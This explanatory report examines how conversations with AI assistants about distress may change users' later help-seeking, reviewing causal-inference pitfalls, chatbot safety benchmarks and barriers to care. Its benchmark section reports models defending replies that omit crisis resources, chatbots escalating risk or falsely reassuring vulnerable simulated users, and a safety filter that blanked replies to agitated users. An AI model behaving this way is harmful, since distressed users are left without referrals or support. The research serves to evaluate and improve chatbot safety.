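# Measuring the long-run effects of AI support conversations on later help-seeking

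## What effect on later help-seeking is to be measured?

Many users of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are built on large language models, write to them about their troubles. A support conversation is an exchange in which a person talks to an AI system about distress, a personal problem or a mental health concern. It can happen in an app sold for companionship or therapy exercises, or in a general-purpose assistant. Much of the research on these conversations is about whether the replies are good or whether the user feels better afterwards. Whether and how the user seeks help from other people, particularly clinicians, over the following months is a separate question and harder to study.

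Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (*Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, 2026) read Reddit discussions and found people using chatbots to work through feelings, reflect on their beliefs and rehearse difficult conversations with other people. In a February survey of 5,119 people, Pew Research Center found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support (*Americans and AI*, 2026). The share is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

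### Help-seeking and its stages

Help-seeking means the steps from recognising a problem to contacting someone for help with it. Researchers have never settled on one definition. Rickwood, Thomas and Bradford (2012), in *Help-seeking measures in mental health*, reviewed more than 300 articles and found that most took the meaning to be obvious. They proposed "the attempt to obtain external assistance to deal with a mental health concern", and asked researchers to state which part of the process they measure (attitudes, intentions or behaviour), over what period, from which source of help and for what concern. Without these details, results about "help-seeking" can be hard to compare. One study may measure whether people say they would see a psychologist next month, while another counts the visits they made last year. An AI conversation could easily change people's intentions without changing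 how many visits they make.

Most models split help-seeking into stages. The model by Cauce and colleagues, which *The Role of Maternal Perceptions and Ethnic Background* applies to adolescent girls, has three: recognising a problem, deciding to seek help and selecting a service. People do not always go through these in order, and some never decide to seek help themselves because someone else mandates the referral. In *Autonomy versus support*, Ishikawa, Rickwood and colleagues (2022) describe a longer process, which begins with symptoms and, after the decision to seek help, includes approaching a source of help and engaging with it. Together, the models give five stages: recognising a problem, deciding to act, choosing a source, making contact and staying. Strictly speaking, staying comes after help-seeking, but a person who sees a counsellor once and never returns may have gained little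 from the first four stages.

Formal help comes from professionals or services, and informal help comes from friends, family or other lay people. *Breaking down barriers to mental healthcare access in prison* notes, in its account of earlier research, that people often confide in friends and family before or instead of seeing a professional, and that those confidants may encourage them to seek formal help or discourage them from it. So an assistant that takes the place of a friend could also remove a source of encouragement to see a doctor.

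To measure later effects, a study must treat the AI conversation as the possible cause and contact with people as the outcome. If the conversation itself counted as help-seeking, every user would have sought help by definition, leaving nothing to measure. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, does count it as help-seeking. There is a good case for that, since 32% of the survey's respondents had no professional or peer available to them at the time.

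### Three outcomes

Trust in clinicians is the first outcome to show any change, because it can shift before anyone books or cancels an appointment. It matters mainly because it seems to influence what people do next. Rickwood, Deane and Wilson (2007), in *When and how do young people seek professional help*, found that young people were more inclined to seek help when they had established and trusted relationships with people who might provide it.

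Delayed treatment is usually measured by time to first contact, which is the period from a defined starting point, such as the onset of symptoms or the first AI conversation, to the first contact with a professional.

Disengagement from care means missing, reducing or ending treatment with a professional while still needing it. It is a main outcome to measure because it can affect many users. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to a chatbot for support. Most were already under a clinician's care, so they could still disengage but could no longer delay a first appointment. Ueda-Ballmer (2026), in *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support*, reports that 28% of the participants who had previously seen a counsellor relied less on human professionals after they began talking to AI about their mental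 health. That figure does not distinguish people who still needed treatment, and so count as disengaged, from people who had finished with it.

### How one conversation could change what comes later

Clinicians worry most about the substitution pathway, in which AI use replaces human help that the person would otherwise have sought. Huang and colleagues describe chatbots as being used alongside friends and therapists, and sometimes in place of them. Only use in place of them can count as substitution, and only if the person would otherwise have gone to the friend or therapist.

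Bridging is the reverse, where AI use leads a person to seek human help that they would not have sought otherwise, or would have sought later. Some of the students in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* thought a chatbot could help people "build up the courage to talk to someone". There is also a little experimental support in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI tools actually help us feel better*, which reports that users were more interested in traditional therapy after talking to a chatbot for eight to ten minutes. However, more interest does not mean that users went on to make an appointment, and the students were mostly describing what AI might do for others.

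A third possibility is that temporary relief delays help-seeking. Distress is part of what moves people to seek help. If a conversation with an AI eases that distress, the person may put off seeking treatment, perhaps repeatedly, without ever deciding against it. The relief could also cause delay earlier, by making a problem seem ordinary. *Non-professional-help-seeking among young people with depression* found that young men in particular treated their distress as a normal part of life, which made them less likely to recognize a problem. Participants in that study were not talking about AI, so extending the finding to chatbots is a conjecture, though not a far-fetched one.

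Another possible effect is a change in what users expect of human helpers, since an assistant is available at any hour and rarely disagrees. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports positive experiences from US users, including getting better advice than family or friends might have given. Cohen (2026), a therapist, writes that clients used to AI may feel frustrated when therapy requires them to slow down or consider a view that does not affirm their own. This is one practitioner's opinion, but such frustration would lead to disengagement and leave time to first contact unchanged. Conversely, users who find a chatbot's advice generic might come to value a counsellor more.

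Finally, the conversation may have no effect on later help-seeking. This should be the default assumption for many users, because most people with mental health problems do not see a professional. Brown, Evans-Lacko and colleagues (2014), in *Seeking informal and formal help for mental health problems in the community*, put the share who do at 30–35%. A user who would not have called a clinic without the conversation, and does not call after it, has not been diverted from care.

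### Path dependence and drift

All of these pathways can start with a single conversation, but they may build up over many. Path dependence is the influence of earlier choices or experiences on later ones. Here, choosing a helper once makes a person more likely to choose the same one next time. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare this to confiding in a colleague for the first time and getting a warm response. The person returns to that colleague and gradually stops considering other confidants. The researchers argue that the pull may be stronger with AI because the assistant is always available, while a friend is sometimes tired or busy, so going back to people comes to feel harder.

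They add that users often drift into AI support rather than choosing it. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor lets slip how anxious they are. The AI replies kindly, and the user confides more easily the next time.

The evidence for path dependence is better than the evidence for drift. In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked participants whether they would like to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. People who got the AI became more willing to choose an AI, including those who had asked for a human, and preferences shifted in the same direction in a 28-day trial with ChatGPT. These are stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom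 the participants turned to afterwards. The evidence for drift comes largely from posts in a Reddit community about AI companionship, and people who vented to an assistant once and thought no more of it are unlikely to post there.

Path dependence can also favour human help. Ishikawa and colleagues list good past experiences of help-seeking among the factors that make young people seek help again, so if an assistant nudges a user towards a first appointment and it goes well, the user may find the second one easier.

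Time to first contact is hard to measure when conversations drift into emotional support from other tasks. If the support began in the third message of a conversation about drafting an email, the user may not be able to say when it began, and may answer "no" when a survey asks whether they use AI for emotional support.

### What makes a difference an effect

The causal effect of a support conversation on a person is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Let Y(1) denote whether the person sees a clinician within six months if the conversation takes place, and Y(0) whether they do if it does not. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, so they cannot observe individual effects and instead estimate an average over many people.

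Comparing later help-seeking between users and non-users can easily mislead, because distress raises both AI use and professional contact, a problem called confounding by need. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of those with severe psychological distress.

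A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 are severely distressed. Among the severely distressed, half talk to an AI, and 40% see a clinician within six months whether or not they talk to it. Among the other 800, a fifth talk to an AI, and 10% see a clinician, again whether or not they talk to it. The conversations therefore have no effect on whether people see a clinician. Yet 56 of the 260 AI users see one (22%), compared with 104 of the 740 non-users (14%), and a careless reader would conclude that AI leads people into care.

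Randomisation deals with this by assigning people to the conversation by chance. On average, the two groups are then alike in severe distress and in everything else the researchers did not measure. Any difference in later visits beyond what chance would produce comes from the assignment.

A trial still estimates only an average effect. If the conversation leads five people in a hundred to visit a clinic and keeps another five away, the average effect on visits is zero, even though it affected ten people. Researchers can partly guard against missing such effects by deciding in advance to analyze groups separately where different pathways seem likely, such as people already in treatment and people who have never had any.

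### Compared with what?

"Without the conversation" can mean several things, and each requires a different study. In the table below, which again uses invented figures, 20% of people see a clinician within six months of a support conversation.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Share seeing a clinician under the comparison | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Does having AI support available change later care? | 18% | +2 points |
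| An AI that behaves differently, for instance by offering to help book an appointment | Which design leads more people to care? | 25% | −5 points |
| A web search | Does conversation add anything to information? | 20% | 0 |
| A talk with a friend | Does AI differ from informal help? | 30% | −10 points |

The same conversation leads people to care, keeps them from it or makes no difference, depending on which row's comparison is used. None of the four comparisons is correct in general. A company choosing between two versions of its assistant needs the second row, while a health ministry that wants to know how the spread of assistants will affect its clinics needs the first.

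Existing studies make different comparisons. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* is an experiment that varies what a chatbot tells students, so it compares AI with AI. Shi and colleagues used five-minute chats to compare AI with a person, although the person was a stranger rather than a friend. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, the developers of a Hong Kong chatbot for depression propose a future trial comparing it with another active digital tool, with usual care in both groups. That trial would be a fair test of whether their chatbot is the better tool, but it could not show what patients would do without such a tool.

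Even "no AI" means different things for different people. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* asked 353 people who had used AI for emotional support what they would do if they could no longer chat with it. About three-quarters said they would have someone else to talk to, and 17% said they would have no one. Having someone to talk to doesn't mean they would do so. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to be a burden.

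### Why fewer visits are not always harm

If a good trial found that support conversations reduce clinic visits, some of the people who stayed away would have got better, perhaps with the AI's help. Others would have had a bad week or a quarrel and never needed a clinician. Ishikawa and colleagues similarly note that self-reliance can work well for minor difficulties but can also keep people from support they need. Rickwood and colleagues cite a 1976 estimate that people take only about one in ten medically significant symptoms to a doctor.

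More visits are not always a gain. Hao Yu, a health researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), says that the US has an acute shortage of psychiatrists and that only half of those with mental health needs receive treatment. When appointments are that scarce, giving one to a person with little need may keep out someone with greater need.

A study that counts visits therefore also has to measure need, at the start and again at follow-up. In the Cauce model, need can mean either the need that diagnostic criteria would establish or the need that the person perceives. An AI conversation could change perceived need without changing diagnosable need, by persuading someone who is ill that they are well, or the reverse.

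### One user over six months

Ruth, an invented user aged 26, has slept badly since November. On the first Sunday in January she asks an assistant to help her word an email to her manager about a missed shift, and in her third message she mentions that she dreads going in. The assistant replies sympathetically, suggests getting up at the same time every day, and adds that a GP could help if the problem continues. She goes to bed feeling better. Suppose that without this exchange she would have seen her GP in mid-February and then started counselling.

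If the assistant substitutes for care, she might return to it most nights and, at the end of June, still be sleeping badly and not have called the surgery. Or each conversation might help her cope for a few days, until she finally calls during a very bad week in late May, twenty weeks after that Sunday instead of six. If the conversations change her expectations, she still sees the GP in February, but in April the counsellor questions her account of the manager. This seems cold to her after the assistant, and she leaves treatment that she would otherwise have continued. If the conversation has no effect, she goes in February, stays in treatment, and forgets that the conversation took place. Finally, the fixed hour might work and her shifts might change, so that by February she has no reason to see anyone.

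For bridging, we assume instead that Ruth would have told nobody without the assistant. She uses it to write down her symptoms, and in March she reads the list to the receptionist.

At the end of March, the surgery's records would show no appointment for Ruth whether she had substituted the AI for a visit, delayed the visit or recovered. By the end of June, they would show the visit if she had only delayed it. To tell substitution from recovery, someone would have to ask her how she is sleeping.

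## What do current chatbot safety evaluations measure?

Ruth's assistant replied sympathetically and mentioned a GP. An evaluator checking that reply for empathy and a referral would have given it the same good marks whether Ruth then saw the GP in February, put it off until late May or never went. Most chatbot safety evaluations likewise score what the assistant writes and don't track what the user does after the conversation.

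### From prompt to score

An evaluation begins with someone writing the user's side of a conversation. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by the company Scale AI, licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, imitating the uneven grammar and shifting moods of someone in distress. The evaluators send these messages to a model and collect its replies. In 419 of the conversations, the user writes more than once, nearly always three times. The model answers each message, but the user's messages are written in advance, so they cannot respond to its answers. Only the model's last reply is scored.

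The evaluators then need a rubric, which is a list of things a good reply would do. In this test a language model drafted the rubrics from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians rewrote most of the criteria and added many of their own. Each conversation ended up with about ten yes-or-no criteria, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

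S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it does not. For example, a hypothetical rubric has three criteria: acknowledging the user's distress (weight 20), naming a crisis line (12) and not moralising (8). A reply that does everything except name the crisis line earns 28 of 40 points, or 70%.

Finally, a judge decides which criteria the reply meets. Here, the judge is a panel of three language models that vote on each criterion. Rein and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations, using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Kappa was 0.73 between the panel and the clinicians, and 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. This suggests that the panel applies the rubric about as well as a clinician would. It doesn't show that the rubric is right about what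 helps, and the researchers found only weak evidence that the score tracks clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

### Spotting distress and acting on it

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, describes research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The Scale AI test, from the same month, found a similar pattern in 25 models. The median model met 82.5% of the weighted criteria for recognising the crisis, 70.3% of those for pointing to resources and 46.0% of those for de-escalation. In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one resource criterion.

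Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations behind that last figure and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, so "fail to refer" is too strong a description. Most of the replies were incomplete or generic. Some, for instance, left out the specific service the clinician had in mind. In about a fifth of the multi-turn cases (those with several user messages), the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. The earlier offer earned no points, although a real user would have seen it.

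The researchers also gave 22 of the models a choice between their own reply, which had failed a criterion, and one that met it. The models usually chose their own, although they could identify the reply that met the criterion once they were shown its wording. For the resource criteria, 39% of their written explanations defended leaving the resource out. The models' choices therefore conflict with the clinicians' criteria for a good reply, and Rein and colleagues leave open which is right. Evidence about what users did after each kind of reply could settle this, but a better rubric could not, because it would still represent only the clinicians' view.

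### Professionals as judges

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous questions. For each question, they rated answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the therapist's answer that had the most votes on the forum. The raters didn't know who or what had written the answers. Each answer received five ratings, for a total of 2,000. On overall quality, Llama averaged 4.29 out of five, GPT-4 3.28, Gemini 3.26 and the therapists 2.60.

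This is weaker evidence against therapists than it looks, because their answers were informal forum posts, all written before 2022, and a post to a stranger is a poor guide to what a therapist does with a client. The models are also several generations old. A more durable finding is that nine language models rated the same answers too generously and missed safety problems that the professionals had noticed. The Scale AI panel did better, perhaps because it applied narrow yes-or-no criteria and had already matched clinicians more closely than other panels.

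The professionals rated overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency, toxicity and whether the answer gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. None of these ratings measures whether the reader becomes more likely to seek help from a person. *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* (Tang, 2026), an article for the University of Southern California, reports that roughly a third of GPT-4's answers declined the question and recommended a licensed professional. The raters also often faulted GPT-4 for being unconstructive and impersonal. Its answers might have sent more people to a counsellor than Llama's, or they might have left readers feeling dismissed. The study could not test either possibility because the people who had asked the questions did not take part.

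### Simulated users

A scripted user's next message stays the same however the model replies, so some evaluators have a second language model play the user. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) defined 30 simulated users by pairing five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as getting approval for something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A judge model scored every exchange on 13 kinds of risk.

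The risk in the chatbots' replies tended to build up over a conversation, and it rose fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Newer models were safer, apart from xAI's Grok models. One of the six aims is directly relevant to delayed treatment because the simulated user plays down symptoms and wants to hear that they are normal. Eight reassuring replies in a row could persuade someone who is ill that they don't need to see a doctor, even though a single one may be harmless, so a test that scores only one reply would miss this risk.

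Other evaluators have made the conversations longer or the users more lifelike. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each of 10 to 15 turns. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic.

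A simulated user, however realistic, does nothing after the conversation ends, so there is no later help-seeking to measure. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the conversation stops after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user judges that it has finished its task. Evaluators could extend the simulation to include whether the user books an appointment, but the result would be a language model's guess about human behaviour, and only data on real people could show whether the guess was any good. The journal version of the study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), includes a validation study with clinicians as annotators, who can judge whether a reply looks risky but have no later behaviour to assess.

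### How often does harm occur in real use?

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*), the broadest review so far, mapped 119 articles. Of the 29 on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested the models on written cases or benchmarks, and only two looked at conversations between patients and chatbots. The review concludes that it remains unclear how often harm occurs and how it affects users. The one survey in this group suggested that harmful content is uncommon for regular users, which is mildly reassuring, but a single survey is a weak basis for an estimate.

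A benchmark's failure rate doesn't measure how often chatbots harm people. A model that fails 5% of prompts that clinicians wrote to be difficult may fail in a different share of real conversations about distress. Diel and colleagues add that tests usually start with an empty chat, while real users have histories and personal settings that can change the replies. Users may also recognise a bad reply and ignore it. The review cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15%, show signs of severe mental distress. That figure counts people in distress, whether the replies helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

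The reviewers looked only for harms, so their work can't show whether the benefits outweigh them. It includes little about effects on later care. One article suggested that a chatbot could damage a patient's relationship with their therapist, for example by giving conflicting advice, and that the patient could then disengage from care.

### The referral message as a surrogate outcome

A surrogate outcome is an easily measured stand-in for the outcome of interest. A score that gives chatbots points for naming a crisis line or suggesting a doctor would be a surrogate outcome if it were used to estimate how many users will get help. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm, and they do not treat them as a measure of care delivered.

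A referral message is a valid surrogate for contact with care only if changing the message changes that contact. A correlation between the two would not establish this. Suppose researchers linked chat logs to clinic records and found that users who received a referral were twice as likely to see a clinician. This could be confounding by need, since an assistant tends to refer the people who sound most unwell. If the company then made its assistant refer everyone, clinic visits might not increase.

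Even if referrals lead some people to care, a change that produces more referrals may alter the conversation in other ways. In the Scale AI test, longer replies tended to score higher. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space to write, but a person in distress may not read a reply that long.

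An assistant can score higher on referrals and still lead fewer users to seek help. In an invented example, a company randomly assigns 1,000 distressed users to each of two versions of its assistant. Version A opens with a long list of services, and 95% of its scored replies contain a referral. Version B first asks what has been happening and suggests a clinic later, so only 60% of its scored replies contain one. In both versions, users who stay after the first reply get help with what to say when they ring a clinic, and 10% of them contact one within six months, compared with 2% of those who leave. Version B would therefore lead more users to contact a clinic if more of them stayed than with version A.

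| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a referral | 95% | 60% |
| Users who leave after the first reply | 700 | 200 |
| Clinic contacts among them (2%) | 14 | 4 |
| Users who stay | 300 | 800 |
| Clinic contacts among them (10%) | 30 | 80 |
| All clinic contacts | 44 | 84 |

Version A scores higher on referrals but leads to about half as many clinic contacts as the other version. With different figures, it could have scored higher on both. Some people who leave after one reply may have left to phone for help, and researchers can't tell them apart from people who gave up by reading a chat log. To validate the referral score, researchers would have to follow users of several such pairs of versions and check whether the version with more referrals usually led to more contact.

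### What single-conversation tests are good for

Following users for six months is slow, and the company may have replaced the model by the end. Evaluators with an automated judge can test a new model on hundreds of conversations before anyone uses it. They can send every model the same messages, so differences between users don't distort the comparison. They can also discover that a model gives dangerous replies without a distressed person having to receive one.

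The tests are also easy to repeat. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) sent chatbots the same five messages about a suicidal friend in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024. Only one of three chatbots mentioned 988, the US crisis line, in the first round, and the replies in the second round gave it more emphasis. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) released 610 mental health conversations from a larger OpenAI test, together with their code, for others to reuse. Developers can tune their models to a published test until a good score means little, so Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private.

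These tests are best at detecting gross failures. In the Scale AI evaluation, one model, as served by its provider, returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning suicide, apparently because a safety filter was reacting to the wrong signal. A developer should fix such a filter before release, without waiting for evidence of how it would affect clinic visits.

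## Why do people delay or avoid professional help?

A referral is useful only if it addresses what keeps the user from getting care. The name of a clinic may be enough for someone who didn't know where to go, but it does little for someone who can't afford the clinic or who expects the problem to pass. Researchers call these obstacles barriers, and had studied them for decades before people began turning to chatbots for support.

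### Most untreated people see no need for treatment

The largest source of evidence is the World Mental Health Surveys, a World Health Organization (WHO) series in which interviewers visit households, diagnose disorders with a standard questionnaire and ask about treatment. *Barriers to 12-month treatment of common anxiety, mood, and substance use disorders* (Viana, Kazdin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 22 of these surveys, covering 102,812 adults in 19 countries. Among people who had had a disorder in the past year, 40.7% thought they needed treatment. Of these, 30.6% received some, compared with 2.5% of those who saw no need. Even a single contact with a GP, a spiritual adviser or a healer counted as treatment. Out of every 100 people with a disorder, about 86 went untreated, including about 58 who did not think they needed treatment.

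The interviewers asked about barriers only if the person saw a need for help, so the percentages below leave out about two-thirds of untreated people. Viana and colleagues grouped 14 possible reasons into five kinds. They compared 2,444 people who got no treatment with 926 who got it more than 30 days after realising they needed help.

| Barrier | No treatment | Treatment after a delay |
|---|---|---|
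| Low perceived severity, including wanting to handle it alone | 52.9% | 83.4% |
| Doubt that treatment works | 44.8% | 49.4% |
| Practical obstacles other than money | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| Cost | 32.9% | 36.8% |
| Stigma | 20.6% | 37.0% |

The first row includes the most common single reason, wanting to handle the problem alone, but doesn't list it separately. *Barriers to mental health treatment* (Andrade, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) reports it separately for 24 countries, where 63.8% of people who had a disorder and saw a need for treatment gave it as a reason. Attitudes like this one were more common barriers than practical obstacles when the disorder was mild or moderate, but less common when it was severe. If that still holds, an assistant may persuade severely ill users to seek care only for them to face a long wait.

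People who eventually got treatment reported more barriers than those who never did, an average of 2.6 against 1.9. This is probably because going through the process gave them more chances to notice what had held them back.

Delays can last for years. *Barriers and facilitators for treatment-seeking in adults* cites WHO figures of 1 to 14 years for mood disorders and 3 to 30 for anxiety disorders, among people who eventually made contact. Such long delays make it hard to detect a change in help-seeking in a six-month study. If half of a group would see a professional within ten years, at a constant rate, the share who go in the first six months is 1 − 2^(−0.5/10), or 3.4%. An assistant that doubled the rate would raise this share only to 6.7%, and a study of a few hundred people could easily miss the difference.

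### Why stigma ranks first in some studies and last in others

Stigma comes last in the table, but reviews of research on young people rank it first. *Perceived barriers and facilitators to mental health help-seeking in young people* (Gulliver, Griffiths and Christensen, 2010) reviewed 22 studies of what adolescents and young adults saw as barriers or aids to seeking help. Stigma came up in 10 of the 13 qualitative studies analysed by theme. Confidentiality and trust came up in six, and self-reliance, trouble recognising symptoms and concerns about the provider came up in five each. A later review of 53 studies, *Why do children and adolescents (not) seek and access professional help*, also found that young people most often mentioned society's attitudes, including stigma and embarrassment.

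Part of the disagreement comes from counting studies rather than people. A theme that comes up in ten studies may have mattered a little to many participants or a lot to a few. Most of the 22 studies also recruited young people regardless of their mental health, so many participants were probably explaining why they would avoid help for a problem they didn't have. The adults who answered these questions in the household surveys had a disorder, thought they needed treatment, and had sought it late or not at all.

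A barrier's apparent importance also depends on whether researchers ask how strong it is. In *Unmet Needs in Mental Health*, a study of adults in Nepal, 51% of participants called the fear of seeming weak a barrier to some degree, but only 5.6% called it a major one. Cost was a barrier for 74.2% and a major one for 38.4%.

Another problem is that researchers classify the same answer differently. Viana and colleagues count wanting to deal with a problem alone as low perceived severity, while Gulliver and colleagues count it as self-reliance. *Barriers to accessing psychotherapeutic care among young adults*, a German survey of 1,301 people with unmet need, counts respondents' belief that they had to deal with their problems alone as internalised stigma. That belief averaged 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 6, while worry that others would think poorly of them averaged 2.44. Whether stigma appears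 to be a large barrier in that survey therefore depends on which answer is counted as stigma.

Survey respondents can also choose only from the reasons they are offered. *Assessing Unmet Need for Mental Healthcare Among Adults in Germany* describes a Eurobarometer poll in which 81% of Germans with unmet need blamed long waiting times, but the poll had no question about stigma. In the paper's own study, which included questions about attitudes, nearly three-quarters of participants with unmet need wanted to solve their problems on their own, and access played a secondary role.

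The main barrier also depends on the type of helper. In one survey that Gulliver and colleagues reviewed, the most common reason for not seeing a school counsellor was a preference for handling problems oneself (45%), while for a psychologist or psychiatrist it was expense (50%). A question about "professional help" in general would not have shown this difference.

### Why people confide in an AI instead of a person

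In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, the 202 US participants, about half of whom (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, chose from a list of reasons for turning to AI rather than to a person. The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Fewer said that professional help was unaffordable (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%), that their problem wasn't serious enough for it (27.7%), or that they feared what might happen if they told a professional (21.3%). When they named their single most important reason, 49.0% chose an interpersonal one, 18.8% a problem of access, and 5.9% distrust or fear of the health system.

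The sample and the list of reasons both favoured that ranking. Seven in ten participants were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so most had got past cost and waiting lists at least once. The list also contained more interpersonal reasons than practical ones. The order could well differ among people who have no clinician. But only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, which suggests that many had someone they could have told but did not want to burden.

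When AI users are asked about professionals instead, their reasons rank in an order closer to that of the household surveys. In *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, Alissa (2026) asked 134 Saudi women, who on average used AI fairly often for mental health purposes, what made professional help difficult. The most common reasons were preferring to deal with problems alone (64.9%) and thinking the problem wasn't serious enough (63.4%), followed by cost (42.5%) and stigma (26.9%).

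These answers are consistent if many users see the assistant as an alternative to a friend. People fear burdening friends and family more than they fear burdening someone whose job is to listen. If so, a study that tracked only appointments would miss much of the human help that AI replaces.

### What an assistant could do to each barrier

None of these surveys shows that AI changes a barrier, but we can describe how an assistant could lower or raise each one, and what researchers would have to measure to find out which has happened.

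Perceived need seems the most promising factor, because so many untreated people don't think they need help. In a Japanese national survey, *Mental illness stigma and treatment-seeking willingness in Japan*, only 49% of those who screened positive for depression or anxiety thought they had needed treatment in the past year. If a user describes three months of broken sleep and lost interest, an assistant could explain that this may be depression, or it could agree that everyone gets tired. Researchers could tell these responses apart by tracking symptoms alongside perceived need, since false reassurance would lower perceived need without changing the symptoms.

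Self-reliance is harder to judge because coping alone sometimes works. An assistant can teach someone a breathing exercise that makes a doctor unnecessary, or it can make another bad month bearable enough to get through alone. A safer measure is the share of all users in each group who, after six months, are still unwell and have not seen a professional. Comparing only the users who are still unwell would undo the randomisation, because the conversations may have changed who is still unwell. Suppose AI support lowers the share who see a professional from 20% to 15%. If the share who are still unwell and have not seen one also falls, from 40% to 35%, people are coping better alone. If it rises to 45%, they are going without care they still need.

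Andrade and colleagues found that doubt that treatment works was also the most common reason for dropping out of care, at 39.3%. An assistant could reduce this doubt by describing what happens in therapy and how long it usually takes to help. It could also put people off therapy if they try a few exercises in a chat, feel no better and conclude that therapy would be similar. To see which happens, researchers could ask users how much they expect treatment to help, then check whether those who start it are still attending after several sessions and, if not, why they left.

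People who avoid help because of stigma may find disclosure easier after practising with a chatbot. A user who has typed "I think I'm depressed" may find it less frightening to say to a sister or a GP. But having a private place to say it may also remove the reason to tell anyone else, and leave the shame unchanged. A questionnaire about stigma might not separate these outcomes, since a user could feel less ashamed in front of a machine but just as ashamed in front of people. A better measure is whether the user has told a person, whom they told and when.

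An AI assistant can't make therapy cheaper or create an appointment, but it can look for a low-cost clinic, explain an insurance form or keep someone company during the wait. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked ChatGPT about access to services, among other things. However, a user who finds the wait bearable may let their place on the waiting list lapse. Researchers can't tell from attendance records alone whether someone gave up or is still waiting, so they also need to know whether users applied for an appointment, stayed on the list and accepted a place when one came up.

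People sometimes have good reason to fear what will happen if they tell a clinician about suicidal thoughts. One participant in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* was afraid of being admitted to hospital because nobody would be there to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease. An AI assistant could explain what a clinician has to report and help plan for the husband's care, or it could become the only place where the user mentions suicide. Counting visits would not show whether people already in treatment are disclosing these thoughts, because they might attend every week without mentioning them. Researchers would have to ask patients whether they have told their clinician what they told the AI.

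Some people also avoid asking for help because they fear being a burden. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* cites experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good the helpers would feel about it. Someone who always takes their distress to an AI has fewer chances to discover this, although the AI could also help them write a message asking a friend to talk. Researchers could ask users at the start of a study to name a friend and rate how willing that friend would be to listen, then ask months later whether they had talked and how it went. The experiments did not involve people in a mental health crisis, and some friends really are exhausted, so the fear may sometimes be justified.

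### Why to record barriers before the conversation

Access to care is an obvious moderator, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect. In a hypothetical example, 30% of users who can get a therapist would see one within six months without AI, and 20% would with it. Users who can't get a therapist see none either way. The effect is −10 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the average effect depends on how many users have access. It is −9 points in a sample where 90% have access and −1 point where 10% do. Two research teams could therefore study the same assistant correctly and disagree about whether it keeps people from care because their samples differ in access.

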